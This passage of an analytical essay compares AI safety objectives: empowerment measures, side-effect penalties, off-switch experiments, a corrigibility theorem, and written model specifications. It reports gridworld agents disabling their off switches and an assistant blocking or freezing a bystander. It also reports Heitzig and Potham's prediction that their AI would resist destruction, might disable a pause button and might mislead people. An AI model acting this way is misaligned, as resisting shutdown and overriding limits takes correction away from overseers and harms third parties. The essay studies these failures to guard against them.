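where $v_h(g)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they wanted it, allowing for their mistakes and the behaviour of others. Squaring rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, scores $4\times(\tfrac12)^2=1$. Because people make more mistakes with long menus, the AI should offer only a moderate number of options.

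In a small grid world, a person was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

### One person's options at another's expense

These experiments involve one assistant and one person. With more people, an assistant may increase one person's options by taking away someone else's, as the landowner does by buying a plot that another buyer wanted.

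Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to grid worlds where an assistant is supposed to help only a user. The user and bystander are both simulated. Each earns a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after fetching a key, and they do not compete, because both can stand on the star at once. The assistant sees neither person's goal. The researchers trained it with four measures of the user's control or choice and tested each in four example grids.

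The bystander lost influence in every grid under every measure. In one grid, the assistant pushed a box out of the user's way and left it blocking the hallway the bystander needed. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and did so more often as training went on.

The researchers then varied the positions of the key and the star in the hallway grid to make 110 layouts. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box. The 96% rate may not hold elsewhere, because all 110 layouts have the same walls and narrow hallway, and the user always starts in the same place. But the experiment shows that the harm can occur without a conflict between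 people's goals if the assistant can control a bottleneck.

When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user's reward was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is an effective way to assist a particular person, and point out that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

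A simple sum also allows large gains for one person to outweigh another's losses. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. Leaving out their adjustment for changes over time, the AI's reward at each moment is

$$-\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}.$$

When two people each have two certain options, their total is −1. If one of them loses an option, that person alone contributes −1. The other person's contribution is always negative, so no gain for them can bring the total back up to −1. Heitzig and Potham therefore describe the measure as protecting a person's last binary choice.

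The protection weakens when more people can gain. Three people with two options each give a total of $-1.5$. If one drops to a single option while the others rise to five each, the total becomes $-1-0.2-0.2=-1.4$, so the AI prefers the change. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham replace $1/X_h$ with $1/X_h^{\xi}$ and prove that gains to $k$ other people who start with two options cannot outweigh one person's drop from two options to one if $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

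### What an AI needs in order to expand people's options

The robot at the locked door needed only a key, but an AI that tried to increase everyone's options over decades would need money, information, influence and a guarantee that it could keep working. The expansion principle therefore gives it most of the reasons to acquire power that it would have if the options were its own. But it should want to use that power to help people, provided its measure of their options is right.

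Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to protect its own existence. If it had a pause button and a destroy button and could disable either, it would usually disable only the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also disable the pause button if it thought its help was valuable enough. They also say its research might increase its own power more than people's, because only it could understand some of the findings. It might even mislead people about one another's intentions if that made them cooperate better.

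Heitzig and Potham are not sure these effects are undesirable, since each would occur only when it increased human power by their measure. But the AI would calculate that increase using its own model of how people behave, and they warn that errors in the model could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

Dependence is another problem. If an AI could either teach people to manage for themselves or do everything for them, the options they have only while it helps them would count as much as options they would keep without it.

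| Plan | Options with the AI working | Options if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Teach people | 5 | 3 |
| Do everything for them | 10 | 1 |

While the AI works, the reward for one person is −0.2 under the first plan and −0.1 under the second, so it prefers to do everything. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might malfunction or turn against people. If we consider a single moment, with $p$ as the assumed chance that the AI has stopped, teaching is better only when

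$$0.2(1-p)+\tfrac{p}{3}\;<\;0.1(1-p)+p,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 13%. A smaller chance might be enough if the failure were permanent and the AI cared about the long run.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure of human power as a constraint. The AI would pursue some other aim while making sure that human power never fell, or never fell below its starting level. They do not develop this version, and they note that the constraint might be impossible to meet. For instance, a drought could reduce people's options whatever the AI did. Comparing human power with what it would be if the AI stayed off would avoid that problem.

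A limit on total human power would still let gains for some people offset losses for others, so each person would need a separate limit. Each limit would also have to apply to what that person could do if the AI stopped. Otherwise, the AI could meet it by making itself indispensable. In Yang and colleagues' hallway example, such a limit would have ruled out leaving the box in the bystander's way, without any loss to the user.

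## Limiting gains as well as losses

Limiting what people may lose does not limit what an AI may gain. A small experiment with an off switch suggests that designers may want both limits. The agent has to reach a goal square in a simple grid world, but the episode ends after two time steps unless the agent disables the off switch by touching it. The agent therefore cannot both finish the task and let the shutdown go ahead.

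### Disabling the off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in this world with several penalties, each based on a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable value. Agents penalized for gains as well as losses did not disable it.

The formula for relative reachability explains the result. If the agent does nothing, it shuts down, and from then on it can reach nothing. The baseline reachability $R(b,o)$ is therefore zero for every outcome, and

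$$\max\big(R(b,o)-R(s,o),\,0\big)=\max\big(0-R(s,o),\,0\big)=0.$$

Once the agent has escaped shutdown, nothing it does counts as a loss by this measure, so it could also break every vase between the switch and the goal without penalty. A two-way penalty adds $|0-R(s,o)|$ for each outcome, so the total grows as the surviving agent can reach more.

Penalties measured from the starting state also kept agents away from the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues add that their result did not hold in another grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. So the outcome depends partly on how designers represent shutdown.

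Turner and colleagues had created the off-switch world for *Conservative Agency*, which also used four other worlds. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 if it caused the side effect the world tested for. Their full method combined a two-way penalty with the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent took no further action. They then tested variations of this method.

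| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Full method, but loss-only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method, but inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Full method, but starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
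| One-step version without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The loss-only version differs from the full method only in how it treats gains, so its row is the clearest evidence for the effect of limiting gains. This version fails because avoiding shutdown does not lower attainable value for any goal, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it.

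The starting-state penalty failed the off-switch test in Turner and colleagues' experiment but passed it in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the penalty weights differed. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, and they report that the starting-state agent avoids disabling the switch only at weights above 1.

### Attainable utility preservation

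Turner and colleagues call their method *attainable utility preservation*. It subtracts their two-way penalty, calculated over a set of auxiliary goals, from the reward for the agent's task. For taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent receives

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and, as before, $Q_i$ is attainable value for goal $i$ and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing.

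Suppose an agent that does nothing could attain values of 10, 20 and 30 on three auxiliary goals. An action that changes these to 12, 14 and 30 has a total change of $2+6+0=8$, or 13% of 60. With a penalty weight of 0.67, this reduces the agent's reward by about 0.09. A penalty on losses alone would count only the drop of 6.

Because of the division, the same weight has much the same effect in different worlds. Designers can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing useful and lower it until the agent does its job. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

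The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues made them by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals but found that five were enough. They suggest that the attainable values of different goals are correlated, because the same act lowers many of them at once. If the values were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to amount to "avoid side effects".

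This might take only a few goals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that pushing a crate into a corner puts half of all states permanently out of reach. The best state for a random goal then has an even chance of being lost. With five independent goals, the probability that all five best states are still reachable is $1/32$, or about 3%.

### When shutdown is two steps away

The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, so a comparison with a single step of inaction is nearly useless. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step. With $\gamma=0.996$, an agent that disables the switch now can attain $1/(1-\gamma)=250$. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on its next move, so Turner and colleagues put its attainable value at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=249$. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though the agent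 will be shut down if it never disables the switch.

With rollouts, the agent compares two longer predictions. In one it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. It is still running at the end of the first prediction and has shut down in the second, so the penalty is large.

An agent needs a model of its world to make these predictions. The *model-free* version instead learns from experience how much each action is worth and compares one step at a time. It disables the switch unless the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is above 1, and at those weights it no longer completes any task that ends the episode. Reaching the goal reduces the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty equals $\lambda$ and the whole task is worth $1-\lambda$, which is negative.

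Real shutdowns are rarely one step away. If the designers plan to switch an agent off in five minutes, a one-step comparison barely penalizes it for preventing the shutdown.

### Tests in a larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and can disturb fragile green patterns that don't count towards its task reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

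This time there was only one auxiliary goal. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning attainable values for that goal. It then trained on its task with the penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

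| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but lowered the agent's reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

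More auxiliary goals did not make the method more reliable. In one set of tests, the average reward fell from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The side-effect score rose from 2.19 with one goal to 3.77 with four. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 5 made the agent stop moving.

These results suggest that the method can prevent damage in a fairly complicated world. They provide little evidence about whether it limits gains, because the score counts only disturbed patterns. The agents also used the one-step comparison that had failed the off-switch test.

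### Penalizing success at the agent's own goal

Turner came to regard gains in power as the more serious problem. A smart enough agent will avoid breaking vases as long as people have power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. If it gains power over people, it no longer has that reason to be careful. Turner conjectured that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents an incentive to seek power. If so, removing the incentive to seek power might prevent catastrophes without anyone having to specify human values.

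Random auxiliary goals measure power only indirectly. A very capable agent might become much better at achieving its own goal while its attainable values for the auxiliary goals barely changed. In 2020 Turner therefore proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

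Here $s_a$ is the state after the agent acts and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after it does nothing. The numerator is the increase in how much of its own goal the agent could achieve from then on. It leaves out the immediate reward, so an agent that makes paperclips can keep making them but is penalized for building a factory that would let it make far more later. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner chose it because the original scaling reduces the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful.

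Unlike a loss-only penalty, this formula penalizes only gains, because the maximum with zero now discards losses. Turner saw no need to penalize losses, since the agent already has a reason to stay able to achieve its goal, and cautious behaviour often means giving up some of that ability. In the off-switch world, the new penalty deterred the agent from resisting shutdown at any weight above 0.125, whereas the original model-free version required a weight above 1.

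At the landowner's site, however, this penalty preserves nothing. Suppose the owner's goal is to build a school. The owner can still build it after WAIT, DISCARD, SWAP or ADD, so the penalty is zero for all four and doesn't deter the owner from felling the orchard. Only the first half of Turner's argument would protect the trees, and it holds only if people are watching and care about the trees.

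Turner did not consider the formula finished. Stuart Armstrong found that rules requiring an agent to keep an ability generally hold up better than rules capping an ability when the agent delegates to another system. This is a problem for designers because they need a cap in the off-switch test.

Turner later warned more generally against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. Reward changes a system during training, but the system may end up pursuing something else. A penalty in the reward might therefore produce an agent that avoids gaining power, or one that only behaved that way in the situations it met in training. The same doubt applies to loss-only penalties.

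### What a two-way rule costs

A two-way penalty treats welcome improvements as if they were damage. At the site, ADD only gains options and DISCARD only loses them, but both receive a penalty of 0.2, while SWAP receives 0.6. An owner who considered only this penalty would therefore choose to fell the orchard for no reason (DISCARD) over exchanging it for a clinic and a workshop (SWAP).

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only losses. Turner and colleagues likewise say in *Conservative Agency* that nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. They still penalize gains because people must also remain able to correct the agent. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid correction has lost none of its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

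Turner points out that a limit on power also restricts agents with good intentions. Such an agent could not single-handedly secure the future against dangerous AI systems, because that would take a great deal of power. Whether this is a drawback depends on how much one would trust any single system with that task.

### Different weights for losses and gains

Losses and gains need not count equally. The general formula that Krakovna and colleagues give for such penalties applies a function to each difference from the baseline, and that function can be steeper for one than for the other. If a loss counts in full and a gain counts for a quarter, the damage in DISCARD still incurs a penalty of 0.2, but the improvement in ADD incurs only 0.05, and SWAP incurs 0.3.

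However, an agent that would otherwise be off can gain no more than all the outcomes on the list, so the penalty for disabling its off switch can never exceed 0.25 before the overall weight is applied. A valuable enough task would outweigh that penalty. Raising the weight on gains would protect the switch, but it would also discourage clinics. The problem arises because one weight covers two very different kinds of gain, which suggests giving the off switch its own rule.

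Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this. A *corrigible* agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi first considers a single round in which an assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. The assistant's objective is a weighted sum of five parts, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference, which rewards waiting for approval.
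2. Switch access, which penalizes any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness.
4. Low impact, measured by a two-way penalty on a set of auxiliary goals.
5. The task itself.

The weights have to be far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a breach of the rules above it. If $B$ is the largest size of the task reward and $c$ is the smallest impact that the rule must deter, one of the conditions is

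$$\alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$ are the weights on low impact and the task. With $B=1$ and $c=0.1$, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. An impact of 0.1 then costs 2.1, while the gap between the best and worst possible task rewards is only 2.

Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and only then pursues its task. The low-impact rule contributes little to the result about the switch, because the assistant gets +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves, and these rewards carry the highest weight. It therefore waits whatever the auxiliary goals are.

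A two-way rule also does much more harm when low impact takes strict priority over the task. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the reward for an omelette to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but under Nayebi's conditions no task reward can outweigh an impact of at least $c$. If the auxiliary goals were the landowner's five uses, ADD would have an impact of 0.2 and a penalty of 4.2, so no need for a clinic, however urgent, could justify it. Designers could leave the clinic off the list, but they would have to know in advance which gains are welcome.

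A second theorem extends the guarantee to several rounds and to imperfectly learned objectives. It limits the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has a measured impact, and the limit rises with the errors in learning and planning. But the theorem assumes that each safety margin exceeds

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, since the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The assumption can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)<1$, that is, $\gamma<1/9$. Increasing the weights does not loosen this bound, because it raises the sum as well as the margin. An agent covered by the theorem values a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and people who worry about power-seeking usually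 have far more patient agents in mind.

To show that people benefit on the whole, Nayebi also assumes what Carey and Everitt call vigilance (the person stops the assistant whenever they should) and caution (stopping it is safe). Corrigibility alone does not guarantee a benefit, since an assistant can obey perfectly and still do harm. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate all five parts for language models, but says that the signals for honesty and impact work for interactions about as long as a chat, and that agents working for hours with tools will need richer data.

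### Written rules for deployed models

Companies that deploy language models also write the models' limits in ordinary language. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists the spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, strengthening people's ability to act, and care. Under a new section on human oversight, models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

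The Model Spec treats gains for people and gains for the model differently. Strengthening people's ability to act is close to applying the expansion principle to users. The section on oversight restricts what the model may do to keep itself running, even if doing so would help with its task. A two-way penalty on the agent's own options cannot make this distinction, because it does not account for who benefits from a gain.

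The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance (OpenAI, 2025) already listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce harm when a model understands its task but makes a mistake carrying it out. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects a model to fill in details its instructions leave open while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Both documents let the model judge which side effects matter, so neither requires it to treat a clinic and a felled orchard as equally important.

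Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its general-access Claude models. The January 2026 version states that humanity does not have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does have to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". This applies the idea behind the preservation principle to a whole civilisation. It is hard to dispute as a reason for caution, but an AI that took it as its only instruction might try to gain control to stop people from making such mistakes. A rule against evading correction prevents the AI from treating that instruction as a reason to gain control.

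It is harder to know how effective written rules are. According to KIberblick, OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several reasons all support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Here, the difficult cases would be those in which a model can avoid a loss only by acquiring something, such as access to an account it needs to stop a faulty script from deleting files.

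### Does the preservation principle need a second rule?

The loss-only agents disabled the switch to earn the reward for reaching the goal, not to reduce their penalty, which would have been zero if they had let the shutdown happen. The preservation principle permitted a gain that the agents sought for another reason, as it does by definition, so it did not turn into the expansion principle in this experiment. On this reading, a rule about gains covers a danger that the principle was never meant to cover, rather than repairing the principle.

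The result also depends on whose options the penalty measures. When the agent disables its off switch, people lose the option of switching it off. A loss-only penalty on people's options would count that loss, but designers would have to give it enough weight, because it would barely change an unweighted average over thousands of outcomes. Nayebi's rule on switch access protects this one option and ranks it above nearly everything else, so it is more an application of the preservation principle to the option people most need to keep than a second principle.

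Money and influence are harder to deal with in this way. An AI that doubles its wealth may leave people able to do everything they can do now, and they lose options only if it later uses the wealth against them. If a designer could predict that use, they could count the loss in advance, as with rollouts for a vase on a conveyor belt. Otherwise, they have reason to cap the wealth itself. The cap is still meant to protect what people already have, so it gives nobody a reason to acquire more. It also restrains an agent that seeks gains for protection.

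But the preservation principle cannot determine how high the cap should be. That depends on how much an AI could own or control before people could no longer overrule it, which cannot be worked out from a list of currently reachable outcomes. The two rules can also conflict. If the orchard will burn unless the manager buys a strip of the neighbour's land as a firebreak, the rule about losses is a reason to buy it and the cap is a reason not to. The manager can ask the owner if there is time, but if the fire is already close, it has to know in advance which rule takes priority.
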